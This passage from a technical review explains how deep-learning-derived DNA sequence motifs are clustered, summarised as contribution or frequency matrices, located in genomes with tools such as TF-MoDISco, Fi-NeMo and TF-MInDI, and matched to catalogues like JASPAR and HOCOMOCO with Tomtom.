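To turn a cluster into a pattern, the program starts with the seqlet that has the largest total score. It adds the others in descending order of total score, aligning each with the running average where their continuous Jaccard similarity is highest, and updates the average after each addition.

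Because the seqlets line up at different offsets, only a few cover the ends of the pattern. The program counts how many seqlets have their centre at each position. It then trims the ends back to where the count reaches 20% of its maximum or 30 seqlets, whichever is larger. It extends the remaining seqlets to fill the whole pattern, using the scores from the original sequences. Finally, it finds the 30-base window with the highest total importance and adds flanking bases, so that all patterns have the same length.

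Some patterns now turn out to have the wrong sign for their metacluster, which can happen when a seqlet was centred on the noisy edge of a motif instead of the motif itself. The program discards these patterns, takes the seqlets from the rest, with their improved boundaries, and repeats the clustering from the beginning. The second round made the results better and more stable, according to Shrikumar and colleagues. More rounds are possible, but the default is two.

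The program next looks for clusters that mix two motifs. For each pattern with more than 30 seqlets, it uses Louvain to divide the seqlets into at most two groups and averages each group separately. If the correlation between the two averages is below 0.8, it splits the pattern and tests each part in the same way.

It then looks for the opposite mistake, where several patterns represent one motif. The program goes back to correlation here, because averaging over many seqlets has removed most of the noise that made correlation unreliable. It also calculates a second similarity, exp(−βd), using the β of whichever pattern has the more tightly packed seqlets. Two patterns merge if they pass both thresholds in any row of this table:

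| Correlation above | Density-sensitive similarity above |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.0001 |
| 0.87 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 0.000001 |

The second measure makes it harder to merge a pattern whose seqlets are all very alike. For two patterns with a continuous Jaccard similarity of 0.8, a β of 10 gives a density-sensitive similarity of 0.017, and a correlation of 0.85 is enough to merge them. A β of 25 gives a density-sensitive similarity of 0.00004, and merging them requires a correlation above 0.87.

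Pattern A may be similar to B, and B to C, even when A and C are clearly different. To avoid merging all three, the program has a separate set of thresholds for patterns that must stay apart, such as a correlation below 0.75 combined with a density-sensitive similarity below 0.1. It goes through the pairs from most to least correlated and skips any merge that would put two such patterns together. If A and B are the closest pair, they merge and C remains separate. The process repeats until no more patterns merge.

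Last, the program breaks up every pattern with fewer than 30 seqlets. It moves each of these seqlets to the remaining pattern it resembles most if the similarity is above 0.2, and discards it otherwise. This threshold is low enough that seqlets with different spacings in the earlier example of a motif with two halves would pass it, since their similarity was one third. A rare motif can therefore lack a pattern of its own in the results, while its sites slightly alter the average of another pattern.

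### What fixes the number of patterns

Users of TF-MoDISco do not specify the number of patterns, but it depends heavily on hand-chosen settings. Shrikumar and colleagues based the merging thresholds on "empirical observations" and expected future versions to refine that step. Two patterns usually merge if their correlation is 0.85 but stay separate if it is 0.83, so a slight change in the data can turn one pattern into two.

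Some near-duplicate patterns remain after clustering, so the number of patterns is not a reliable count of the motifs a network has learned. When several patterns matched the same group of known motifs, *The evolution of gene regulation* counted only the seqlets of the largest one, on the reasoning that such similar patterns would mostly contain overlapping seqlets. This is plausible because TF-MoDISco lets neighbouring seqlets overlap by up to half, and two overlapping seqlets can include the same site.

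The minimum cluster size and the cap on the number of seqlets together determine how rare a motif can be and still appear. If a pattern needs 30 seqlets and the cap is 2,000, as in tfmodisco-lite's example command, a motif must account for at least 1.5% of all seqlets. With the 50,000 seqlets that *ChromBPNet* used for quick checks, the threshold falls to 0.06%, and with a million it falls to 0.003%. A low cap is fine for spotting a common artefact, but failing to find a rare motif in such a run is only weak evidence that it is absent.

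Large caps became practical when tfmodisco-lite reduced the time and memory that clustering requires. Its developers compared three versions on data from ATAC-seq, an experiment that measures how accessible DNA is, with a cap of 100,000 seqlets:

| Version | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original TF-MoDISco | 5 hours | 35 GB |
| tfmodisco-lite 1.0.0 | about 4 hours | 13 GB |
| tfmodisco-lite 2.0.0 | just over 1.5 hours | 8 GB |

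The page for the original TF-MoDISco code now directs general users to the new version, tfmodisco-lite. Its first release was an exact reimplementation apart from one minor fix. From version 2.0.0, the results may differ slightly from the original's, partly because the developers switched to faster sorting algorithms. Sorting can affect the results because averaging and merging both work through a ranked list, and two algorithms may order tied items differently. Anyone trying to reproduce a set of patterns needs to know the version as well as the settings.

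Some settings have to change with the data. *Predicting mean ribosome load for 5'UTR of any length using deep learning* used RNA sequences of only 50 bases, which a default seqlet of 41 bases would nearly fill, so it used 20-base seqlets and 15-base patterns. The analysis found the same motifs with gradient × input scores as with DeepLIFT scores. This suggests that the choice between the two attribution methods mattered little here, although both runs depended on the same clustering procedure.

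Studies that cover many cell types have to merge patterns twice, first within each cell type and then across them. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* ran tfmodisco-lite separately for each cell type, with up to a million seqlets of each sign, and then collapsed similar patterns across cell types. The researchers also inspected the patterns by eye and dropped ten cell types whose networks had mostly learned low-complexity patterns (simple, repetitive sequences), which left 189 cell types.

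*CREsted* describes software for modelling the DNA elements that switch genes on in particular cell types. The software merges patterns from separate runs when their similarity passes a threshold. It keeps the most sharply defined pattern to represent each group and discards poorly defined patterns that appear only once. This shortens the list but may remove a cell type's own version of a motif.

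Small differences between runs can affect how people interpret a pattern. *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes* recovered patterns from networks for different people and matched them to JASPAR motifs. Slight differences in base frequencies were enough to change which motif matched best, so the paper used a weighted vote among each pattern's five best matches to assign it to a group of similar JASPAR motifs.

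*A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* used a simpler method, agglomerative clustering, which starts with every seqlet on its own and repeatedly joins the closest groups. With the "complete linkage" rule, the distance between two groups is the distance between their two least similar members. The researchers stopped at a distance of 0.05, so no cluster could contain a pair further apart than that. They pooled the seqlets of two networks before clustering so that they didn't have to match up two separate lists of patterns afterwards. A single threshold is easier to understand than TF-MoDISco's long series of rules, but unlike them, it doesn't adjust for loose and tight motifs.

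### Describing seqlets by their resemblance to known motifs

TF-MINDI compares seqlets with a library of known motifs instead of with one another. *System-wide extraction of cis-regulatory rules*, a study of human nervous system development, presents TF-MINDI as a way to group and label candidate binding sites and then find which combinations matter in each cell type.

The library comes from *SCENIC+*, which gathered more than 49,000 motifs from 29 collections and merged the duplicates, leaving about 33,000. To save time and memory, TF-MInDI's *Preprocessing* tutorial clusters the library and samples from each cluster, keeping 3,989 motifs in total.

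For each seqlet, the program scales the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and reverses their signs if their average is negative. It then compares the seqlet with every motif in the library using Tomtom, a program that finds the best alignment of two motifs and calculates how likely such a good match would be by chance. The resulting list of 3,989 match scores describes the seqlet. Because of the sign reversal, sites for the same motif can join the same cluster even if some raise the output and others lower it, whereas TF-MoDISco would separate them.

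The remaining steps are standard for grouping high-dimensional data. In *Evolutionary transfer learning enables organism-wide inference of mammalian enhancer landscapes*, Qiu, Daza and colleagues (2026) reduced each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of scores that vary most. They then linked each seqlet to its 15 nearest neighbours and ran Leiden clustering on the resulting network.

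Leiden's resolution setting here multiplies the link strength expected by chance, so higher values produce more, smaller clusters. Qiu and colleagues set it to 3.0, the value in TF-MInDI's tutorials. At that setting, two groups that each hold 10% of the links merge only if more than 30% of each group's links lead to the other, compared with 10% at a resolution of 1. TF-MInDI's *Clustering and Pattern Analysis* advises users to try a different resolution if the labels do not seem specific enough, so the number of clusters depends partly on the user's judgement.

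The main benefit is that the clusters come with labels. Each seqlet is labelled with the protein family of its best match in the library, and each cluster gets the most common label among its seqlets. In the tutorial, 679,653 seqlets from many cell types form 61 clusters, and the user can immediately count how often each family's sites occur in each cell type. To make the same comparison with TF-MoDISco, the user must run it separately for each cell type, merge the resulting patterns and match them to a catalogue.

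A shared library also makes it easier to compare species. Qiu and colleagues analysed predicted enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that boost gene activity, taking the 2,000 most specific to each class of cell in mice and in humans. In both species, they found sites for the MEF2 family in heart muscle and for the RFX family in neurons, which agrees with what biologists already knew. Two families seemed to differ in importance between mouse and human B cells, but their clusters together made up less than 0.5% of the seqlets, and Qiu and colleagues caution that the difference may be due to the clusters' small size.

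The labels are broad, and some are indirect. The largest group in the tutorial, with a quarter of all seqlets, is the C2H2 zinc finger family, whose members bind very different sequences. One library entry shown in the tutorial has no directly measured factor. Its annotation lists POU2F1, E2F1, YY1, PAX4 and POU2F2 because their motifs look similar. These proteins belong to several families, but the entry has the single label "Homeodomain", and any seqlet that matched it best would get that label too.

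All 679,653 seqlets in the tutorial received a family label, though some are probably noise. According to the tutorial, noisy seqlets have low scores, and low-scoring seqlets are spread fairly evenly across the clusters. Each seqlet is labeled with its nearest family, however poor the match, so the label alone does not establish that the seqlet is a binding site for that family.

The same problem affects motifs that are missing from the library. Here are invented match scores for four seqlets and a library of only three motifs, where higher numbers mean better matches:

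| Seqlet | GATA | ETS | bHLH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATA site | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unlisted motif, first site | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Unlisted motif, second site | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The GATA site is far from the rest. The two sites for the unlisted motif are almost as close to the noise seqlet as they are to each other, and all three would be labeled "ETS". TF-MoDISco would compare the two sites directly, which could show that they are nearly identical.

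An unlisted motif has a better chance of forming its own cluster with 3,989 motifs than with three, because its sites may share a distinctive set of partial matches. The cluster's label will still be misleading. The tutorial shows how to save memory by storing only the 100 best matches for each seqlet, which discards most of the weaker ones. To catch a new motif, a user would have to look at how good the best matches are and at the pattern that TF-MINDI builds by aligning each cluster's seqlets.

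Schreiber's pipeline in tangermeme relies on known motifs even more. It skips clustering, matches each seqlet to a motif database, and counts the matches. This is quick and doesn't require choosing the number of clusters, but it can only count motifs already in the database.

Older motif libraries leave out more motifs. Jolma and colleagues clustered their 177 new motifs with 1,405 established ones into 613 groups, 92 of which contained only new motifs. A library compiled before their study would have had no close match for the motifs in those 92 groups.

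## What a recovered pattern is: contribution, frequency and individual occurrences

After clustering, "motif" can refer to three things. A cluster's contribution weight matrix (CWM) gives the average attribution score of each base at each position. Its frequency matrix gives how often each base occurs at each position. A motif instance is a single occurrence of the pattern in one sequence. The two matrices often look alike, but they can differ in which bases they mark as important, and neither shows where in the sequences the pattern occurs.

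### Two averages of the same seqlets

Here are four invented seqlets that the program has already aligned, with the attribution score of each base:

| Seqlet | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C 0.0 | G 0.6 | A 0.5 | T 0.5 | A 0.8 |
| 2 | C 0.1 | G 0.5 | A 0.6 | T 0.4 | C 0.0 |
| 3 | C 0.0 | G 0.7 | A 0.4 | T 0.6 | G 0.0 |
| 4 | C −0.1 | G 0.6 | A 0.5 | T 0.5 | G 0.0 |

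The frequency matrix comes from counting the bases in each column. For the CWM, one adds up each base's scores in a column and divides by the number of seqlets, so a seqlet with a different base at that position counts as zero:

| Position and base | Frequency | CWM entry | Average score where the base is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, C | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2, G | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3, A | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
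| 4, T | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5, A | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5, C | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5, G | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The C at position 1 has almost no effect on the network's output, so its CWM entry is zero. But every seqlet has a C there, so in the frequency matrix it looks as essential as the G next to it. The A at position 5 has the highest score in the whole example, but it occurs in only one seqlet, and in the frequency matrix G looks like the preferred base at that position.

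The CWM does pick out the A but understates its importance. Each CWM entry is the base's frequency multiplied by its average score where it is present, here 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Dividing the CWM by the frequency matrix shows how much a rare base matters when it occurs (last column). Another option is to average the hypothetical scores, since every seqlet has one for A at position 5 whichever base it contains, but those scores are only estimates.

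### BPNet's 51 patterns

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) introduced the CWM and the network BPNet in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. They trained BPNet to predict where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. The data came from ChIP-nexus, a version of ChIP-seq that locates binding much more precisely by using an enzyme to trim each piece of DNA back towards the bound protein. They then ran TF-MoDISco separately for each factor, with a cap of 50,000 seqlets, and obtained 51 patterns in total.

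Eighteen of the patterns had frequency matrices more than 40 bases long, far longer than a normal binding site. Their information content, which measures how fixed the bases are, was also unusually high, at 30 to 100 bits. A position contributes 2 bits if it always has the same base and 0 bits if all four are equally common, so a six-base motif has at most 12 bits. A 30-bit pattern would match random DNA about once in a billion positions, so its many near-identical copies must have a common origin.

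Most of the 18 overlapped known repeated elements. The most common were parts of endogenous retroviruses, which are the remains of viruses that inserted themselves into the genome and then copied themselves to many other places. Copies of one element have similar bases along their whole length, whether or not a protein binds there, so the frequency matrix is long and uniformly strong. The CWMs of the same clusters, however, highlighted only a few short stretches, which resembled the motifs of the four factors.

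The C at position 1 of the toy example has real counterparts that are dozens of bases long. For a repeat, the CWM is the more useful matrix, but its values depend on what the network could learn. If bases always occur together in a repeat, the network can learn which of them matter only from other sequences. It seems plausible that BPNet did this, because the motifs highlighted inside the repeats also occur outside them.

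Repeats can also create misleading rules about motif spacing, because a common spacing may mean only that the sites were copied together. Avsec and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of motif instances and found that 83% of the most frequent 1% of distances came from endogenous retroviruses. Many of these distances were longer than 20 bases, which is more than expected for two proteins that bind side by side.

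The other 33 patterns were recognisable binding motifs, but some differed only slightly from each other, as one might expect after four separate runs. The researchers clustered the patterns by similarity, inspected the clusters by eye, and usually kept the most abundant version found for the most relevant factor, which left 11 representative patterns. These included motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, two factors that were not in the training data but whose sites helped the network predict the binding of the four that were.

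The choice of 11 was partly a matter of judgement, but the patterns were fairly stable. Five networks trained on different subsets of the data gave broadly the same motifs. In a later study of mouse stem cells, *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, TF-MoDISco found a motif for Oct4 on its own, but not consistently across networks trained on different parts of the data. The researchers dropped this motif, which had only 132 instances, often in endogenous retroviruses, and little support from the binding data at those sites.

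### The flanks of the Nanog motif

In the main Nanog motif, some bases are important without being especially common. The motif's CWM shows A and T bases recurring about every 10.5 bases on both sides of the core, but its frequency matrix does not. This spacing is one turn of the DNA double helix, so these bases all face the same side of the molecule.

Suppose 30% of the seqlets have an A at one of these flanking positions, close to the share of A in ordinary DNA. The frequency matrix would show nothing unusual. If each of those As scores 0.1 and the other bases score zero, the CWM entry for A is 0.03. A series of such small entries at regular intervals is easy to see against a background of zeros.

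Avsec and colleagues also found that pairs of Nanog instances in the genome tend to be a multiple of about 10.5 bases (one helical turn) apart. Attribution scores helped to select these instances, which weakens the evidence. If the network gives a site a higher score when another site is one turn away, such pairs are more likely to be selected. Binding measurements provide a better check. Measured Nanog binding was higher on average when two sites had the preferred spacing, and editing one region's DNA in living cells changed nearby binding as the network predicted.

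### What averaging hides

Both matrices treat positions separately, so they can't show that a factor accepts certain combinations of bases but not others. Suppose half of a factor's sites have CG at two neighbouring positions and the other half have TA. Both matrices will show C and T at the first position and G and A at the second. When either matrix is used to score new sequences, CA and TG will score as highly as CG and TA, although none of the sites contain them. TF-MoDISco's splitting step can also fail to separate the two groups, since their averages may still be highly correlated if they differ at only two positions of a long motif.

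Variable spacing causes a similar problem. Zinc-finger proteins bind DNA with a row of small domains called fingers, and some can leave an extra base between two fingers. *tfmodisco-lite* (2023), a summary of a SciPy conference talk, states that a single matrix cannot describe such a protein. If the program clusters sites with and without the extra base together and aligns them by their first half, the second half of the pattern will mix two versions one base apart.

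Averaging also removes the context of each site. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, networks that predicted DNA accessibility gave positive scores to some sites for the factors NFY and YY1 (or its relative YY2) and negative scores to others. Patterns with negative scores tended to lie near the centres of nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around, and away from the most accessible point of each region. TF-MoDISco separates seqlets by sign, so it kept the two kinds of site apart, but this does not help when context changes only the size of a score. A CWM for sites that score 0.1 in half their surroundings and 0.9 in the other half will look the same as one for sites that always score 0.5.

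### Finding the instances

The seqlets in a cluster don't include every instance of a pattern, because TF-MoDISco caps the number of seqlets and discards some. The traditional way to find more instances is to scan sequences with the log-odds form of the frequency matrix. The scan finds every stretch with the right letters, including those that have no effect on the network's output.

Avsec and colleagues instead scanned the attribution scores with each CWM. At every position, they calculated a contribution score, which is the sum of the absolute attribution scores under the CWM. They also calculated a match score, which is the continuous Jaccard similarity between the CWM and those attribution scores, after scaling both to the same total. A stretch counted as an instance if it met three conditions:

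- Its match score was above the 20th percentile for the pattern's own seqlets.
- Its contribution score was higher than the lowest among those seqlets.
- Its letters were more probable under the frequency matrix than under the background.

Suppose the sequence CGATG occurs in two places. A scan of the letters alone could not distinguish the two copies. The G, A and T of the core score 0.72, 0.6 and 0.6 in the first copy and 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05 in the second, and all other scores are zero. Both copies have a match score of 0.80 with the toy CWM from earlier, because their scores have the same proportions. But their contribution scores are 1.92 and 0.16, and the lowest contribution score among the four toy seqlets is 1.6, so only the first copy counts as an instance.

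The first condition always excludes about a fifth of the pattern's own seqlets. In the toy example, it excludes seqlet 1, the one with the important A. Its match score is 0.64, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for the others, because the A dominates its attribution scores but is only a minor entry in the CWM. Strict matching can therefore remove variants whose distinctive features are already weak in the average.

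For BPNet's 11 representative patterns, the scan found 241,005 instances in 147,974 regions of 1,000 bases. About half of the regions had at least three instances, although neighbouring regions can overlap and share some. On chromosomes excluded from training, more of these instances coincided with a clear binding signal than of those found by MEME or HOMER, which use only the sequence. The difference was largest for the short Nanog motif.

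These totals depend on the thresholds. *Transfer learning reveals sequence determinants of the quantitative response*, a study of how cells respond to different amounts of a transcription factor, used a similar scan but targeted weak binding sites. It lowered the match threshold to the 10th percentile and set the contribution threshold at the 0.5th percentile. Instance counts from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same rules.

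A list of instances also leaves out some of what the network has learned. Avsec and colleagues used linear models to predict how much DNA accessibility changed after other researchers removed Oct4 or Sox2 from the cells. Models that used the output of BPNet's last shared layer made better predictions than models that used only the motif instances. That layer's output evidently contains useful information beyond which motifs are present, such as how they are arranged.

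### Fi-NeMo: making patterns compete

Scanning with one CWM at a time can label a single site as an instance of several similar patterns. *Fi-NeMo* (Wang and Kundaje, 2025) presents a program that fits all the patterns together. It approximates the attribution scores of a whole region as the sum of a few copies of the CWMs. Each pattern has a coefficient at each position, and any coefficient above zero marks a candidate instance.

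The program chooses the coefficients c that minimise

½‖S − R(c)‖² + λ Σ c, with every c ≥ 0

Here S is the table of attribution scores for the region. R(c) is the reconstruction, which places each CWM at its position, multiplies it by its coefficient and adds up the results. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which makes most of them exactly zero. (The documentation in Kundaje Lab's *finemo.hitcaller* omits the ½, but the code's update rule includes it.)

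The weight of the penalty, λ, is 0.7 by default, and it works almost like a minimum similarity. Before fitting, the program scales each region's scores so that their average square per position is 1. It also scales each CWM to length 1 and adjusts each coefficient for the strength of the scores around it. If only one pattern is a candidate at a site, its coefficient is then above zero when

m·s / √(‖s‖² + 1) > λ

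where m is the CWM and s is the set of scaled scores beneath it. Without the "+ 1", the left side would be the cosine similarity between the two. A site with strong scores, say ‖s‖² = 25, needs a cosine similarity of just over 0.71. A site with weak scores, say ‖s‖² = 1, needs 0.99. A final filter removes any remaining instance whose cosine similarity is below λ.

Suppose that patterns A and B compete to explain a site with strong scores. They have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the site matches A perfectly. If the program tested each pattern separately, both would easily pass. When it fits them together, it raises A's coefficient until the left side of the condition above, computed from the unexplained part of the scores, is exactly 0.7 for A. The left side for B is then only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so B's coefficient stays at zero.

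Wang and Kundaje recommend the default λ for accessibility data and suggest 0.6 for ChIP-seq. Values of 0.8 or 0.9 give fewer instances with closer matches. By default, the program uses the actual scores for both the region and the patterns, according to Kundaje Lab's *finemo.main*, but it can use hypothetical scores for either or both.

Because Fi-NeMo scales every region separately, it can find as many instances in a region where all the scores are tiny as in one where they are large. Users who want only influential sites have to filter the instances by their unscaled scores. Fi-NeMo's report also compares its instances with TF-MoDISco's seqlets. Poor overlap is a useful warning, but good overlap shows only that the two programs agree about the same attribution scores.

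### One lexicon from 189 cell types

A project that covers many cell types needs one list of patterns, so that a pattern has the same name in every cell type. *Multiomics and deep learning* presents the Human Development Multiomic Atlas, which covers 817,740 cells from 12 fetal organs. The researchers sorted the cells into 203 types and trained five networks for each type to predict how accessible its DNA is. They excluded ten types because their patterns were too repetitive and four because the predictions were poor, which left 189 types and 945 networks.

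The tfmodisco-lite runs used attribution scores averaged over each cell type's five networks and produced 6,362 patterns, or about 34 per cell type. The researchers merged these automatically. They first grouped patterns with similar frequency matrices, within each organ and then across organs, keeping positive and negative patterns apart. Within each group, they then used TF-MoDISco's merging procedure to combine nearly identical patterns, which reduced the list to 834.

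The last step was manual. They compared each pattern with 5,193 known motifs, merged further near-duplicates, and excluded 107 patterns that were noisy, repetitive or mostly made up of CG pairs. The final lexicon has 508 patterns, so the manual merging must have removed another 219. More than half of the 508 are composites, which contain two binding sites. Another 38 resemble nothing in the databases. Only 15 have negative scores, yet in several organs those 15 account for more than a third of all instances.

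The size of the lexicon therefore depends on several similarity thresholds and on the researchers' judgment of which patterns were duplicates. Averaging patterns to merge them can also blur small differences between cell types.

The atlas used two runs of Fi-NeMo to find instances, both with λ at 0.8. The first run used all 834 patterns. This gives a composite an advantage over its two parts, because one copy of it can explain the scores of both sites with only one coefficient. The second run left out the composites and used the other 436 patterns, so that the individual sites within composites could also be labelled.

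For each cell type, the researchers then averaged the attribution scores of all the instances of a pattern and compared the result with the original CWM. If the correlation was below 0.9, they discarded every instance of that pattern in that cell type. This check catches patterns whose instances differ from the CWM on average, but it would miss a few bad instances among many good ones. Where instances with the same label overlapped by more than three bases, they kept the one most similar to its CWM.

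The average cell type had 839,544 motif instances, with two to eight in each accessible region. Cell types with more accessible regions had more instances, and the researchers expect that deeper sequencing would reveal more. A motif's low count in one cell type may therefore partly reflect the amount of data for that type.

### Patterns from a language model's predictions

TF-MoDISco can cluster any table with a score for each base at each position, even if the scores are not attributions. In *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast*, Chao, Magzoub and colleagues (2025) applied it to the predictions of a DNA language model. They trained the model on 165 fungal genomes to predict hidden bases from the rest. They later adapted the model to predict gene activity and called the resulting network Shorkie.

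To score a sequence, Chao and colleagues hid 15% of its bases at a time until the model had predicted every position. They then converted the predicted probability p of each base into the score

(p + ε) log[(p + ε)/p̄]

where ε is 0.0001 and p̄ is the average of the four adjusted probabilities at that position. Since the four probabilities always add up to 1, p̄ is always about 0.25. If the model gives G a probability of 0.97 and each other base 0.01, G scores about 1.3 and the others about −0.03. If it considers all four equally likely, they all score zero.

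TF-MoDISco sampled a million seqlets from these tables, using the full 16,384 bases of each input instead of only the middle 400. The resulting patterns included motifs for yeast transcription factors such as Reb1 and Cbf1, the start signals of protein-coding regions, and the signals that mark where the cell cuts out parts of an RNA.

The program still produces a matrix called a CWM from such data, but its entries show how confidently the model can predict a base from its surroundings, not how much the base changes a predicted measurement. This brings the CWM closer to a frequency matrix. It also makes repeats a problem again, because a model that has seen many copies of an element can predict all of its bases. Chao and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding stretches of DNA with more than 7% repeats and giving the remaining repeated bases a tenth of the normal weight in training.

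## Comparing recovered patterns with known motifs

TF-MoDISco doesn't label the patterns it finds. To find out which protein might bind a pattern, analysts search a catalogue of reference motifs for similar ones, usually with Tomtom. Any pattern will resemble something in a large enough catalogue, so the search also has to estimate how good a match would occur by chance.

### How Tomtom compares two motifs

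Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying similarity between motifs*, introduced Tomtom, which compares two frequency matrices column by column. Each column holds the probabilities of the four bases. Of the seven column measures they tested, Euclidean distance was the best at retrieving the right motif. The minus sign makes higher scores better:

similarity(X, Y) = −√[(X_A − Y_A)² + (X_C − Y_C)² + (X_G − Y_G)² + (X_T − Y_T)²]

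Tomtom slides one motif along the other without gaps, on both strands, and adds up the scores of the overlapping columns. Identical columns score 0. A column that is always A scores −0.28 against one that is 80% A and 20% G, and −1.41 against one that is always G.

These sums depend on how many columns overlap, so Tomtom converts each one to a p-value. It first compares every column of the query with every column in the catalogue, which shows how often a random column would score that well. It then rescales the scores to whole numbers from 1 to 100 and adds one column at a time:

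A_(i+1)(x) = Σ_y A_i(x − y) f_(i+1)(y)

Here f_i(y) is the fraction of catalogue columns that score y against the query's column i, and A_i(x) is the probability that the scores of the first i columns sum to x. The recursive caller in tangermeme uses the same kind of calculation for attribution scores.

Suppose a query has three columns, and against each of them 10% of catalogue columns score 2, 20% score 1 and 70% score 0. A random alignment reaches the maximum total of 6 with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 and a total of 5 with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.2 = 0.006. An alignment that totals 5 has a p-value of 0.001 + 0.006 = 0.007.

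Tomtom keeps the alignment with the lowest p-value, P*, and corrects for having tried N alignments:

p = 1 − (1 − P*)^N

Finally, it multiplies p by the number of motifs in the catalogue to get the E-value, the number of matches this good expected by chance in the whole search. For example, if the best of 40 alignments has a p-value of one in a million, p is 0.00004. The E-value is then 0.04 in a search of the 1,019 vertebrate motifs in JASPAR's main collection, but 0.11 in a search of all 2,633 motifs in that collection, so the same match would no longer pass a cutoff of 0.05.

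Gupta and colleagues checked the p-values by searching with motifs whose columns they had shuffled, and found that the p-values were rarely wrong by more than a factor of two. They also rebuilt JASPAR motifs from small samples of each motif's binding sites and searched for the originals. The original was the best match, with an E-value of at most 0.01, in 92.7% of searches with five sites and 99.0% with ten. But JASPAR had only 107 motifs then, and now has about 25 times as many, including many closely related ones. A pattern from a network is also not a sample of the reference motif's own sites.

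Patterns with long flanks can produce false matches. Two columns in which every base has a probability of 25% are identical, so they score 0, just like two columns that are always A. Tanaka, Bailey and colleagues (2011) point out in *Improved similarity scores for comparing motifs* that this is why Tomtom sometimes aligns the uninformative parts of two motifs and returns a clearly spurious match.

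### How many matches to expect by chance

Suppose an analyst compares a meaningless pattern with 1,000 independent reference motifs and accepts any match with a p-value below 0.001. On average, there will be 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 match. The probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the analyst would label about 32 of 50 meaningless patterns as known motifs.

Real catalogues contain groups of similar motifs, so false matches cluster. If the 1,000 motifs were 100 families of ten identical ones, a meaningless pattern would still have one false match on average, but the matches would come ten at a time. Only 9.5% of meaningless patterns would match anything, but those would have ten matches that agreed, which would look much more convincing than one.

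The E-value corrects for the number of reference motifs but not for the number of patterns. With 50 meaningless patterns and an E-value cutoff of 0.05, one should still expect up to 2.5 false matches. Near-duplicate patterns make this harder to judge, because each copy is another chance to match. *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes* (2026) compares an evolutionary search for motifs with MEME, and therefore skips any candidate whose core resembles one already chosen.

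Many studies use a q-value instead. According to *tomtom intro*, a documentation page, this is the lowest false discovery rate at which the match would count as significant. A q-value cutoff can be more lenient for patterns from large families. If a GATA pattern has 19 true matches among GATA relatives, a 5% cutoff can also accept one false match, since one in 20 is 5%.

Tomtom's null distribution also treats columns as independent. Some real motifs contain long runs of G and C, so two of them can resemble each other by chance more often than the p-value implies. Such a resemblance is weak evidence that the same protein binds both.

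### The catalogues

CORE, the main collection in JASPAR's 2026 release, covers species from plants to humans. Ovek Baydar and colleagues examined 11,565 candidate matrices and added a motif to CORE only if they found independent support for it in the literature. Another 1,231 good-quality motifs without such support are in a separate collection, UNVALIDATED.

HOCOMOCO focuses on humans and mice. Version 14 has 1,595 motifs for 1,107 human transcription factors. CIS-BP, a third widely used catalogue, contains motifs from many sources, plus motifs for unmeasured proteins inferred from those of related proteins with similar DNA-binding domains.

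HOCOMOCO's motifs come from five kinds of experiment. ChIP-seq measures binding in living cells, and the other four measure it outside cells. HT-SELEX mixes a protein with random pieces of DNA and sequences the pieces the protein binds. GHT-SELEX does the same with pieces of the genome, and SMiLE-seq does the selection in a microfluidic device. Protein-binding microarrays measure how strongly a protein binds to thousands of DNA probes on a slide.

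HOCOMOCO's *Technical Terms and Acronyms* explains how the catalogue grades its motifs. A motif gets an A if at least two kinds of experiment produced it, a B if at least two experiments of the same kind did, and a C if only one experiment did but the motif passed expert review. The few D-rated motifs in the main collection come from an older release.

Catalogues can also contain mistakes. According to HOCOMOCO's *FAQ*, version 13 had swapped the motifs of the factors TTF1 and MYRFL. Anyone who matched a pattern to either motif before the correction got the wrong name, however good the match was.

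### Why a match usually names a family

Related transcription factors have similar DNA-binding domains and often bind almost the same sequences. HOCOMOCO groups its 1,595 motifs by similarity into 648 clusters. JASPAR summarises its vertebrate motifs in 233 "familial" profiles, each covering more than four motifs on average. The best match within such a group may score only slightly higher than the others, by a margin that depends on which experiment produced the reference motif.

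AP-1 shows the difficulty. It consists of either two JUN proteins or a JUN protein paired with one from the FOS or ATF family. *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the networks' motifs for the JUN protein JUND included matches to FOS, FOSL1, FOSL2, ATF2 and ATF3, and interprets these as motifs of JUND's binding partners. That is plausible, but two JUN proteins recognise much the same sequence as a JUN–FOS pair, so a match to FOS does not establish that FOS was present.

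Identifying which protein in a family binds a motif requires evidence beyond the motif match. *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes* reports a rare variant that disrupted an OCT-family motif in cells derived from B cells. The match narrowed the candidates to that family, and the researchers suspected OCT2 because it is specific to B cells. Existing ChIP-seq data showed OCT2 at the same site in another person's cells, and in a test with short pieces of DNA, OCT2 bound the intact motif in preference to the disrupted one.

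### Choices that change the match

Analysts usually trim the pattern's flanks before searching. In the individual-genomes study, TF-MoDISco's patterns were all 30 bases long. Before comparing them with one another, the researchers removed positions from each end that made up 5% of the total information content.

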